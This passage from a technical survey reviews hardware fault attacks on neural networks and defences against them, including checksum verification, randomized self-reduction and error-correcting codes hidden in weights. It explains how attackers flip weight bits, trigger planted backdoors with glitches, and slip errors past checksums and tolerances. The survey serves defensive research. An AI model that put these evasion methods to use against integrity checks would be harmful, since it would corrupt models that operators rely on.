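Reloading the network removes the bit flips, so an inspector who loads a fresh copy from disk will find nothing wrong. The defender has to check the copy that is answering requests. Comparing its individual answers with recorded ones is more sensitive than measuring overall accuracy. If a fault changes 5% of ordinary answers, 100 randomly chosen test inputs will reveal it more than 99% of the time. The comparison would still miss a fault that affects only inputs with the trigger.

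Roy and colleagues propose keeping weights out of the 4-kilobyte memory pages in which they had found flippable cells. This restored the network's accuracy and left the attacker with only the effect of the patch. Depending on the module, it rules out between 7% and 61% of pages for storing weights. The defender also needs a complete list of flippable cells. That list can become outdated, because stronger hammering can flip cells that weaker hammering leaves intact, as GPUThor did on graphics cards.

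### Making the network itself sturdier

Some defences change the network instead of protecting the memory, so that each bit flip does less harm. The simplest is clipping, which limits how large a value one layer can pass to the next, even when a flip has made a weight enormous.

When Hong and colleagues capped activation values at 6 in AlexNet, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 2.8%, but accuracy fell from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap at the largest value seen in normal use preserved accuracy and left 5.3% of weights vulnerable. Capping gives real protection against flips at random positions but little against an attacker who can choose which bit to flip, because even 2.8% of AlexNet's 61 million weights is 1.7 million targets, and one flip in any of them is still enough to damage accuracy.

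Rakin, He and Fan retrained a network while flipping one damaging bit for each batch of examples, hoping that it would learn to tolerate such errors. This did not make the attack any harder, because the attacker could always find other damaging bits among the network's roughly 93 million.

Changing how the weights are distributed or stored works better. In *RA-BNN*, Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared several such methods on ResNet-20, a small classifier with ten categories.

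| Version of the network | Accuracy when intact | Chosen flips needed to reduce it to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit weights | 91.7% | 20 |
| Clustered weights | 90.0% | 42 |
| Network 16 times larger | 93.7% | 49 |
| Weight reconstruction | 88.8% | 79 |
| Binary weights | 89.0% | 89 |
| RA-BNN | 90.2% | 2,519 |

Clustering trains the weights to gather around one positive and one negative value, so that a bit flip can turn fewer small weights into large ones. Weight reconstruction spreads an error over neighbouring weights. If the weights are binary, a flip only reverses a weight's sign. RA-BNN uses binary weights and also reduces the signals between layers to single bits, then widens the layers to recover the lost accuracy. The widened network takes slightly less memory than the 8-bit network.

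The number of bit flips needed to destroy a network's accuracy does not reliably predict the number needed for other attacks. Forcing RA-BNN to classify every image as one chosen class took only 226 flips. *T-BFA* (2020) reports success rates above 97% for targeted attacks on clustered and binary networks, with about two and five times the usual number of flips, respectively. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) likewise found that clustering and wider layers increased the number of flips its attack needed but never stopped it.

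Estimates of how many bits an attacker can flip have also become dated. Rakin, Yang and colleagues regarded 5,000 flips as a practical limit because an earlier Rowhammer attack had needed 95 hours for 91 flips. At that rate, 5,000 would take about seven months. In 2026, GPUThor produced up to 1,500 flips an hour on a graphics card without ECC, though the attacker could not choose their positions.

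Another argument for binary networks has weakened. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) argued that they were safe from its attack because the attack could use only one flip per memory page and a binary network fills few pages. *ROBBIN* used 70 to 86 flips in 13 to 16 pages, so attacks are no longer limited to one flip per page, although its designers did not test binary networks.

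### Spreading out the large inputs

For language models, Liu and Chen address the large inputs directly. Before each protected layer, they mix the inputs by a rotation *Q*, and they apply the reverse rotation to the weights in advance. Apart from rounding, the output stays the same:

*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*)

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 6 and 0, with weights of 0.05 and 0.03, so the output is 0.30. The simplest rotation replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Applied to the inputs and to the weights, it gives inputs of 4.24 and 4.24 and weights of 0.057 and 0.014, and the output is still 0.30. An error of 1.28 in the first weight now changes the output by 5.4 instead of 7.7. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a full rotation spreads the 6 across all of them, at about 0.09 each, and the same error changes the output by 0.12.

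The eight language models then withstood between 79 and more than 100 chosen bit flips, compared with 2 to 18 before. Reading a prompt took 5 to 14% longer, and producing each further token took up to 10% longer. A rotation that other researchers had designed for compressing models did about as well on the five larger models, so most of the benefit for those models seems to come from using a rotation at all rather than from the choice of rotation.

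The effort an attack would require is less certain. The search used one established method and stopped at 100 flips, and a better method might need fewer. Exactly reproducing one of the original single-bit failures would mean changing between 1,906 and 12,197 bits, but Liu and Chen do not claim that every successful attack needs that many. The protection also does not cover scale factors, stored word representations, or the rotation's settings, so an attacker could target those instead.

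None of these methods restores the original weights, as Rahaman and colleagues point out for clipping and retraining. The methods keep no record of the correct values. If a flip turns 0.05 into −1.23, clipping limits the effect and rotation dilutes it, but the stored number remains wrong and later flips add to the damage. Operators also lose a reason to reload the network if the method hides the effect of the first few flips.

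## Protecting the arithmetic of an accelerator, 2018 to 2026

A transient fault in the arithmetic leaves the stored weights intact, so inspecting or reloading them does not help. The device has to check the computation itself to catch the wrong answer.

### Faults in running networks

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) ran small three-layer networks on an 8-bit microcontroller and disturbed single instructions by firing a laser at the chip while it computed an activation function. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, for example 2 into 0.88. If the processor skips the negation of *x*, the result is 0.12, so an output *y* becomes 1 − *y*. The same kind of fault reversed the sign of tanh, another activation function, and made ReLU, which normally replaces only negative sums with zero, return zero for every input. According to *Triggering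 Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026), changing the network's answer took 5 to 15 such faults and became harder as the network grew.

A single fault in the output layer can be enough to determine a network's answer. In *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) attacked softmax, the function that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. A clock glitch ended its loop after the first class. The other classes kept a probability of zero, so the network output the first class whatever the picture showed. The team timed the glitch by matching the chip's power consumption to a recorded pattern, which a real attacker could also do.

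Hommes and colleagues used a fault to trigger a backdoor. They altered a network before deployment so that one unusual value in an input or intermediate result would make it output a particular class. They then produced that value with an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage glitch. Once the value appeared, the network output that class for every test image. When the trigger was in the second layer, four standard methods for finding backdoors mostly missed it, because the image itself contained nothing suspicious.

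The 2026 results in the table are theirs. They also list the experiment on the Intel stick. Lee, Kim and colleagues cite the 93% figure.

| Method | Device | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, 2018 | 8-bit microcontroller | Activation functions | 5 to 15 faults to change an answer |
| Clock glitch, 2024 | Reconfigurable chip | Fully connected layer | Up to 93% of inputs put in the attacker's class |
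| Electromagnetic pulse, 2025 | Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | Fully connected and convolutional layers | 21% of pulses |
| Electromagnetic pulse, 2026 | 32-bit microcontroller | A pixel during copying | 34.3% of pulses |
| Voltage glitch, 2026 | 32-bit microcontroller | A pixel during copying | 32.2% of glitches |
| Electromagnetic pulse, 2026 | 32-bit microcontroller | One multiply-and-add instruction | 13% of pulses |
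| Electromagnetic pulse, 2026 | 32-bit microcontroller | A convolutional layer | 5.8 to 20.2% of pulses |
| Voltage glitch, 2026 | 32-bit microcontroller | A convolutional layer | 99.9 to 100% of glitches |

These rates are not comparable, since some count wrong answers and others count one exact change to one byte. The 21% may also include lasting damage, because Kučerák and colleagues found that pulses could leave the same model of stick corrupted until they reloaded the network.

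Most experimenters also had help that an attacker would lack. Hommes and colleagues made the device signal when the targeted operation began. Without such a signal, timing the fault is a large part of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues report that precisely timed clock glitches are 100% reproducible, while randomised ones succeed 75% of the time at best. *DeepStrike* (2021) also criticises earlier attacks for assuming full knowledge of the network and its implementation.

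None of the devices in the table is a data-centre accelerator, but *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that caused brief errors in a GPU by manipulating its voltage and frequency settings.

### A checksum that survives multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a table of weights multiplies a table of inputs. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham showed how to check such a product with far less work than recomputing it. Their method, algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), works because adding up the rows before the multiplication gives the same result as adding them up afterwards.

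Suppose the inputs are 5 and 6 in the first row and 7 and 8 in the second. The device adds a third row to the weights, containing the sum of each column, and multiplies it like any other row.

| | Weights | Product, first column | Product, second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 2×5 + 1×7 = 17 | 2×6 + 1×8 = 20 |
| Row 2 | 3, 5 | 3×5 + 5×7 = 50 | 3×6 + 5×8 = 58 |
| Check row | 5, 6 | 5×5 + 6×7 = 67 | 5×6 + 6×8 = 78 |

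Each column of the product should add up to its entry in the check row, and both do: 17 + 50 = 67 and 20 + 58 = 78. If a fault turns the 20 into 28, the second column adds up to 86, which is 8 too high.

To repair the error, the device also needs to know its row. It can add a column of row sums to the inputs, here 11 and 15. The first row of the product should then add up to 2×11 + 1×15 = 37. The actual sum is 17 + 28 = 45, again 8 too many, so the device subtracts 8 where the wrong row and column cross. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes an alternative that uses a second sum, with each entry weighted by its position. Dividing the error in that sum by the error in the plain sum gives the position of the wrong entry.

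The extra work is small for large matrices. A product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries, and each takes *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, for a total of about 2*n*³ operations. Detecting an error takes about *n*² additions to sum the columns of the weights, 2*n*² operations to multiply the check row by the inputs, and *n*² additions to sum the columns of the product:

4*n*² / 2*n*³ = 2/*n*

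In the example this nearly doubles the work, with 10 extra operations on top of 12. For *n* = 4,096 it adds only 0.05%.

Measured overheads are much higher. Gao and colleagues report an average of 11.98% on the Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, compared with over 200% for duplication. *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, by Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, cites more than 60% for large networks. The overhead is that high because the check has to read so much data from memory.

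### When the check agrees with the error

Suppose a fault in memory has already changed the weight 1 in the first row to 9. If the device computes the column sums now, it gets 5 and 14. The check row of the product is then 123 and 142, and the columns of the wrong product add up to the same numbers. The check passes because both calculations used the wrong weight.

The defender therefore has to compute the sums from a clean copy of the weights and store them where the attacker cannot change them. With the original sums, 5 and 6, the check row is still 67 and 78, and the device raises an alarm. The sums thus also serve as a checksum on the weights. They take little space. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 8-bit weights, each sum fits in 20 bits, so all 4,096 sums occupy 10 kilobytes, compared with 16.8 megabytes for the weights.

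Computing the column sums of the weights in advance also saves time. When a language model generates one token at a time for a single user, the input has only one column and the product takes about 2*n*² operations. Recomputing the sums for each product would add another *n*², or 50%.

Checksums do not detect wrong inputs, even when the checksums themselves are stored safely. If a pulse changes a pixel before the multiplication, as in the experiments by Hommes and colleagues, the device correctly multiplies the wrong value, so the checksums still match. ABFT also does not cover the activation functions between the matrix products, which the 2018 laser attack targeted.

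An attacker with precise control can make errors cancel as well. Adding 8 to the 20 and subtracting 8 from the 58 leaves the column sum at 78. If the device checks rows too, the attacker needs four matching errors, at the corners of a rectangle. Multiplying the rows by secret random numbers before adding them would make such errors hard to prepare. With multipliers of 3 and 7, for instance, the errors of +8 and −8 would change the sum by 8×3 − 8×7 = −32.

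Huang and Abraham designed ABFT for accidental errors, and its record is mixed even against those. Gnad and colleagues exposed GPUs to neutron beams, which cause random errors like those from cosmic rays. In an object-detection network, ABFT corrected about 60% of the silent errors, which are wrong results without any crash or warning. According to Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, a 2025 study of production machines with defective hardware found that the check missed the errors on 14 of 15 machines. The study attributed the misses to errors small enough to pass as rounding.

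### How much disagreement to allow

An ABFT check adds the same numbers in different orders and compares the results. Integer sums are exact, so any mismatch means an error. Floating-point sums are rounded, so they can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a format common in AI accelerators that keeps only eight significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two sides of a floating-point check therefore rarely match exactly, even on perfect hardware. The device has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide errors within that tolerance.

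The classical tolerance is the number of terms in each sum multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation. The theory behind this formula holds only if the product is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the product is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula is useless in bfloat16.

Khosla measured a tolerance instead. He multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a healthy Nvidia T4 and recorded about 80 million differences between the two sums. He fitted a curve to the largest 1% and extended it to the difference that a fault-free product should exceed only once in a million times. He then flipped bits in the results and counted how often the check detected them with this tolerance.

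| Bits flipped in the result | Detected, one flip | Detected, four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the check caught 76% of single exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set before the experiment. Some of the misses happened because flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 changes the sum by less than the size of the result.

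By Khosla's figures, the tolerance for a row of 4,096 results is about 13, while a typical result in that row is about 21 in size. An attacker could therefore change one result in every row by more than half its usual size without triggering an alarm. The effect on a network's answer would depend on the network, and Khosla did not test it.

His own analysis missed errors because some flips made the difference between the sums infinite or "not a number", and a simple comparison with the tolerance did not catch all of these values. The check must explicitly treat such values as alarms, or it will miss some of the worst faults.

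Gao and colleagues calculate a separate tolerance for each row from the data. They estimate how widely the numbers vary from their mean, largest and smallest values, using the fact that

variance ≤ (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum)

The method takes a single pass through the data. In bfloat16, the resulting tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier statistical method. The check produced no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. It detected every flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit.

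The two studies differ on the effect of matrix size. Gao and colleagues detected fewer of the smaller errors in larger matrices, while Khosla found no effect when he lengthened the sums from 512 to 8,192 terms. One difference is that Khosla measured a new tolerance for each length, whereas Gao and colleagues calculated theirs from a formula.

Many accelerators add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result, so a better option is to check before that rounding. Gao and colleagues estimate that this makes the tolerance about 1,000 times finer, but it requires changing the program that performs the multiplication.

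*TAO* (2025) sets tolerances for other operations too, using theoretical bounds and measurements on different devices. It treats each operation separately because following rounding errors through a whole deep network is impractical. Khosla also describes work on integer accelerators that ignores errors until they noticeably worsen a network's answers, for example by raising a language model's perplexity by 0.3. This avoids needless repairs, but the limit is based on typical errors, and an attacker would look for unusually harmful ones.

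### Selected layers, value ranges and outputs

Duplication can cover what ABFT leaves out, and repeating only the most sensitive layers keeps the overhead down. Breier and colleagues, in *The Weight of a Bit*, cite simulations in which selective redundancy with voting improved the fault tolerance of an 8-bit image classifier by about 96%. They also mention DeepDyve, which checks a network's answers with a much smaller network. Both approaches suit random faults better than attacks, because an attacker can target an unrepeated layer or look for a wrong answer that the smaller network also accepts.

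As with flipped weights, experiments have given conflicting results about which layers are most sensitive. Hommes and colleagues cite one study in which voltage glitches in early layers caused the most wrong answers, and another in which the fully connected layers, usually near the end of the network, were most vulnerable.

Slooff and colleagues tested full triplication on a program that learns by trial and error and keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. In a simulated traffic-light controller, a single infinite value in the table made vehicles wait 148 times as long. Three copies of the table and a majority vote corrected the faults the researchers injected. However, all three copies learned from the same reward signal, so a fault in that signal would corrupt them all. The voting code was also unprotected. The researchers did not test attacks on several copies at once,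 and glitches could still halt the device.

Clipping, a simpler method, limits the values passed between layers. Gnad and colleagues set the limit at 1.3 times the normal maximum in two image classifiers and 10 times in an object detector. With these limits, the share of silent errors under the neutron beam that changed the answer was 14.1% for the detector and 4.8% for one classifier. For the other classifier it fell from 37.2% to zero, although with so few errors the true share could still be as high as 31%. Clipping would also have stopped the infinite value in the traffic-light controller, but it does not stop a fault that produces a value within the normal range, such as a sigmoid output of 0.12 instead of 0.88. Hommes and colleagues planted the value 127 in a convolutional layer, which is the highest a signed 8-bit integer can hold but still a valid value.

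Another check tests whether the softmax probabilities add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fault halves the total, the probabilities add up to two and the check raises an alarm, even though the first class still has the highest probability.

The check does not detect the attack by Lee, Kim and colleagues. When the loop stops after the first class, the total is 7.39 and the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, which still sum to one. Counting the loop's rounds would catch this early stop. Hommes and colleagues describe an earlier defence that counts the rounds and also starts the total at a random value. Lee, Kim and colleagues added their own checks to softmax and sigmoid, and report that these prevented wrong answers with negligible extra computation.

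### Computing with disguised inputs

Running the same calculation twice gives an attacker two chances to cause the same error. Randomized self-reduction makes the two runs different. The device adds a random number *r* to the input *x*, performs the calculation, and removes the effect of *r* afterwards. For a multiplication by a weight *w*,

*w*·*x* = *w*·(*x* + *r*) − *w*·*r*

If a weight is 3, an input is 5, and a fault forces the bit worth 16 to 1 in the main product, two ordinary runs both give 31 instead of 15, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. With *r* = 4, the main product is 27, where that bit is already 1, so the device gets 27 − 12 = 15. With *r* = 10, the fault changes the product from 45 to 61, and the device gets 61 − 30 = 31. The results differ, so the device raises an alarm. The check would still miss an error that always added 16, because both results would then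 be 31.

The idea comes from research on unreliable programs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a program that adds wrongly for 15% of inputs. Errors become exponentially rarer if each sum is split into random parts, the process is repeated several times and the majority answer is taken. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (Erata, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use the method against physical attacks, on cryptographic code. Researchers have since applied it to matrix products, convolutions and the sigmoid function.

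Each function needs a suitable identity. For the sigmoid σ, the ratio σ(*x*)/(1 − σ(*x*)) equals e^*x*, so dividing the ratio at *x* + *r* by the ratio at *r* gives the ratio at *x*. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that discovers such identities automatically, including one for the sigmoid.

Hommes and colleagues tested the method on the copying routine they had attacked. The protected routine reads each pixel twice, masks each reading with a different random number, removes the masks and compares the results. It also reads back what it has stored. Of 500 pulses, 21.4% raised an alarm and none succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 0.6% for single pulses at that moment. The random numbers probably contributed little, because the routine applies them only after reading the pixel. If a fault turns both readings into zero, both results are still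 zero after the masks are removed, and the comparison passes.

Two well-timed faults can therefore defeat the protection, but they must occur within 400 nanoseconds of each other. The team's pulse generator needed 800 nanoseconds to return to full strength after a pulse, but another generator on the market needs only 10.

The multiply-and-add instruction performs most of the computation in a convolution, and its protected version takes ten instructions instead of one. Hommes and colleagues expect the protection to make the network roughly ten times slower. In simulation, they found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to bypass it. Like ordinary repetition, the method does not detect corrupted weights.

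## Correcting codes hidden inside the weights, 2019 to 2026

An error-correcting code (ECC) can repair a weight that has changed in memory, which checking an accelerator's arithmetic does not do. However, the code's check bits typically add 12.5% to server memory and, according to *RangeGuard* (2026), 6.25% to GPU memory. Several research groups have avoided this overhead by storing the check bits inside the weights, in bits that hardly matter. In an 8-bit weight, the sign bit affects the value 128 times as much as the lowest bit, so it makes sense to give up the lowest bit to protect the sign bit.

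The simplest scheme is weight nulling, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2017. It hides parity bits in the weights and sets a weight to zero if its parity is wrong. If a flipped sign bit turns 0.05 into −1.23, nulling reduces the error from 1.28 to 0.05. Nulling cannot restore the original value, and like any parity check, it misses pairs of flips.

### A free bit in seven of every eight weights

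*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) fits a full SECDED code inside the weights. The method works because most trained weights are small. In nine image classifiers with 8-bit weights, at most 0.22% of the stored integers had an absolute value of 64 or more. In two's complement, the top two bits of any integer from −64 to 63 are identical. For example, 5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. The second bit only repeats the sign, so a device can store part of the code there and restore the original bit later by copying the sign bit.

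Eight 8-bit weights occupy 64 bits. A weight between −64 and 63 needs only seven bits, so seven such weights free seven bits in the block. Used as check bits, these are exactly enough for a SECDED code to protect the remaining 57. The large weight could be anywhere in the block, and recording its position would take space, so Guan and colleagues trained the networks to allow a large weight only in the eighth position. After each batch of examples, they cut any larger weight in the first seven positions back to 63 or −64. The accuracy of SqueezeNet, a small classifier, initially fell from 57.0% to 11.5% but recovered to 57.1% after about four passes through the training data.

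The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when 0.1% of their stored bits flipped at random.

| Network | No protection | Parity, faulty weights set to zero | Ordinary SECDED | In-place SECDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 21.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 64.8 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Extra memory | None | 12.5% | 12.5% | None |

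The remaining losses come from blocks with two or more flips. At this error rate, these make up about 0.19% of blocks, or roughly 2,800 in ResNet-18.

The scheme protects as well as ordinary SECDED against one or two flips but not against three, although Guan and colleagues describe the protection as equal. With seven check bits for 57 data bits, every check result that an odd number of flips can produce matches that of a single flip. The decoder therefore miscorrects every triple flip, whereas the usual code flags some of them. Guan and colleagues tested only random errors, but an attacker could deliberately put two or three flips in one block. The scheme also needs a small change to the ECC hardware, so owners of existing GPUs cannot simply add it.

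Later schemes hid check bits without retraining the network. In *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (2022), Lee and Yang report that their networks kept their accuracy at error rates 15 times the limit for in-place SECDED and 122 times the limit for weight nulling.

Floating-point weights also have spare bits. In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) copied each weight's top exponent bit into its two lowest fraction bits and took a majority vote among the three when reading the weight. In a 16-bit number, overwriting those fraction bits changes the value by at most 0.3%, far less than flipping an exponent bit does. In simulations on two small image classifiers, SECDED preserved accuracy up to an error rate of 0.001%. The copied bits kept the networks usable at 0.003%, and the two methods together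 did so at 0.01%. The copies add little protection against an attacker, because the positions of all three bits are public and changing the exponent bit takes only two flips instead of one.

### Errors that come in bursts

A single physical fault often flips several neighbouring bits, which SECDED cannot repair when they are in the same word because it corrects only one error per word. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports that a code that corrects two errors takes about four times the circuit area of SECDED, and recommends interleaving instead. With interleaving, a burst of two flips causes one error in each of two words, and SECDED corrects both.

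Bursts are harder to handle when check bits are hidden in the same weights they protect, because a burst can damage both the data and the bits needed to repair it. Kamineni, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) designed E3-CODE, an embedded code for networks with error rates of up to 6%, and tested it with bursts. E3-CODE keeps the check bits near the data and treats all layers alike. The table gives their results, as Rahaman and colleagues later summarised them, for classifiers with 1,000 categories after bursts had flipped 6% of the bits. Opportunistic parity, from 2021, is another hidden-parity scheme. The last column is an average over eight tests.

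| Scheme | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-V2 | EfficientNet-B0 | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 76.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 100% |
| Weight nulling | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Opportunistic parity | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 65.1% | 20.9% | 0.5% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 70.0% | 36.9% | 1.8% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H, a stronger version | 74.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 94% |

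### Moving the check bits to sturdier layers

SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, protects only part of the network and hides the check bits in the rest. Its name stands for a long description of the method, which has four steps:

1. Flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time, measure how much accuracy the network loses, and rank the layers.
2. Select the most fragile layers, up to a limit of 10 to 40% of all weights in most tests.
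3. Take the top three or four bits of each weight in those layers and compute check bits for them.
4. Hide the check bits in the low bits of the sturdier layers, which Rahaman and colleagues call carriers.

The check bits come from a BCH code, named after its inventors, Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem. A BCH code can correct any chosen number of errors in a codeword if it has enough check bits. In a 127-bit codeword, correcting each additional error takes about seven more check bits. SANAI's stronger code corrects 12 errors. In the version for language models, each codeword protects 48 bits, the top four from each of 12 weights, and SANAI stores 88 check bits for them.

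This is a lot of data to hide. Each protected weight needs 4 × 88/48 = 7.3 check bits, and a carrier weight holds up to five. If SANAI protects a share *ρ* of the weights, the check bits fit only if

7.3*ρ* ≤ 5(1 − *ρ*)

so *ρ* can be at most about 41%. Protecting only the top three bits raises the limit to 48%. A carrier that holds five check bits has only three bits left for its own value. Even so, Rahaman and colleagues report that embedding the check bits did not reduce the accuracy of their ten- and 100-category classifiers.

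A secret key determines how SANAI hides the check bits. In the simplest version, it XORs each check bit with a secret random bit and writes the result into the lowest bit of a carrier weight. Someone without the key sees only random-looking low bits. The device uses the key to recover the check bits, and the decoder then repairs the top bits of the protected weights.

### How many codewords survive

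If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the decoder fails when more than *t* of the *n* bits are wrong:

*P*(failure) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *t* + 1 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. For *n* = 127, *t* = 12 and an error rate of 6%, the chance of exactly 13 errors is

C(127, 13) × 0.06^13 × 0.94^114 = 2.15%

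The chance of exactly 14 errors is 1.12%, and the chance of exactly 15 is 0.54%. Adding the remaining terms gives a failure probability of 4.2%.

Rahaman and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound for error rates below *t*/*n*, which is 9.4% here:

*P*(failure) ≤ e^(−2*n*(*t*/*n* − *p*)²)

This bound shows that the failure rate falls exponentially as codewords get longer, if *t*/*n* stays the same. For these numbers, however, it guarantees only that at most 74% of codewords fail, so the exact sum is much more informative.

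SANAI's best-known result is that networks lose about one percentage point of accuracy at an error rate of 12%, although by this reasoning it should fail at much lower rates. It did better because the main tests put errors only in the protected layers. The carriers stayed intact, so the check bits were always correct and only the 48 data bits of a codeword could be wrong.

| Error rate | Failures if all 127 bits are exposed | Failures if only 48 data bits are exposed |
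|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 900 million |
| 6% | 1 in 24 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 12% | 3 in 4 | 1 in 290 |

Rahaman and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that errors from Rowhammer or a reduced supply voltage are localised. But a low voltage would also damage the carriers if they were in the same memory. In some language-model tests, the check bits did not all fit into the carriers, so SANAI put the rest in protected layers, where they were exposed to errors. At an error rate of 6%, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. In a separate test with clean carriers, the same model's perplexity did not change at that rate.

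Rahaman and colleagues also tested one small classifier, ResNet-18, with errors in the carriers. Its accuracy was 89.3% at a 12% error rate, compared with 93.1% when the carriers were clean. They credit a secret permutation that scatters the check bits, without which accuracy was 78.8%. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts that about three-quarters of the codewords would fail. Scattering should not help against errors that are already random, because it does not change the average number of errors per codeword.

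Some networks lost well over one point, even with clean carriers. At 12%, ViT-B/16 lost 7.7 points and one version of EfficientNet-B0 lost 9.6, although several larger classifiers lost less than one. Rahaman and colleagues tested the language models only up to 8%.

SANAI also did slightly better than E3-CODE-H in the burst tests, keeping 97% of accuracy on average compared with 94%. The two sets of tests used different trained networks, and E3-CODE-H kept a slightly larger share on both 1,000-category ResNets. Some of the same researchers worked on both schemes.

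Error rates this high are much more relevant to failing or undervolted memory than to Rowhammer. GPUThor flipped about 0.004% of the bits on the most vulnerable graphics card that Lin and colleagues tested, so 12% is roughly 2,700 times that share. For security, how well SANAI withstands a few well-chosen flips matters more.

### Scattering an attacker's flips

Attacks tend to concentrate on a few sensitive areas of a network. SANAI's lighter code corrects up to four errors in a codeword covering 24 weights, so if those weights were neighbours, five flips in one area could defeat it. SANAI therefore uses its key to shuffle each layer's weights before grouping them into codewords, a technique called keyed interleaving. Neighbouring weights usually end up in different codewords, and an attacker without the key does not know which weights share a codeword.

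Suppose a layer has 1,000 codewords and the attacker flips one bit in each of 100 weights. The expected number of sets of five flips that share a codeword is

C(100, 5) / 1,000⁴ = 0.000075

so the chance that any codeword fails is about 1 in 13,000.

Rahaman and colleagues prove their bound by assuming that flips are scattered independently, but all the protected bits of one weight belong to the same codeword, whatever the permutation. An attacker could use the same 100 flips to change all four protected bits in 25 weights. Two such weights in one codeword cause eight errors, and the lighter code can correct only four. The chance that at least one pair shares a codeword is about 26%. The stronger code is harder to defeat this way because an attacker would need four such weights in one codeword to exceed the 12 errors it can correct.

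Keyed interleaving worked well in the main attack test, which used Rakin, He and Fan's search method to choose 500 flips in a ten-category ResNet-18. With neighbouring weights grouped together, 22 codewords had more than four errors and accuracy was 10.1%, the same as without protection. With the secret permutation, no codeword had more than three errors and accuracy returned to 94.9%. Rahaman and colleagues used the same flips for both layouts, so the attack did not adapt to the defence.

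Results were worse for a 1,000-category ResNet-18 with 10% of its weights protected:

| Chosen flips | Accuracy, neighbouring weights grouped | Accuracy, secret permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| 150 | 11.9% | 70.6% |
| 250 | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

With the permutation, the decoder corrected every codeword even at 500 flips. The network still failed because enough flips had landed in the unprotected 90% of its weights. Despite the stronger code, EfficientNet-B0 also ended at 10.3% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten categories.

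### Attackers who know the defence

SANAI's strongest guarantee covers attacks that flip only sign bits. In the language-model version, each codeword contains 12 weights, and the decoder can correct up to 12 errors per codeword. It can therefore repair a protected layer even if an attacker flips every sign bit, provided that the check bits are intact. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this by flipping about 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights. They call the attack adaptive because they chose the flips based on how they affected the repaired model.

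An attacker has to put 13 errors in a codeword to defeat it, which means flipping at least two bits in some weight. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew this and targeted Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. The intact model had a perplexity of 17.65, and without protection 26 chosen flips raised it to 11,935. The table shows the perplexity after SANAI's repair.

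| Wrong bits | Neighbouring weights grouped | Secret permutation, attacker without the key | Secret permutation, attacker with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

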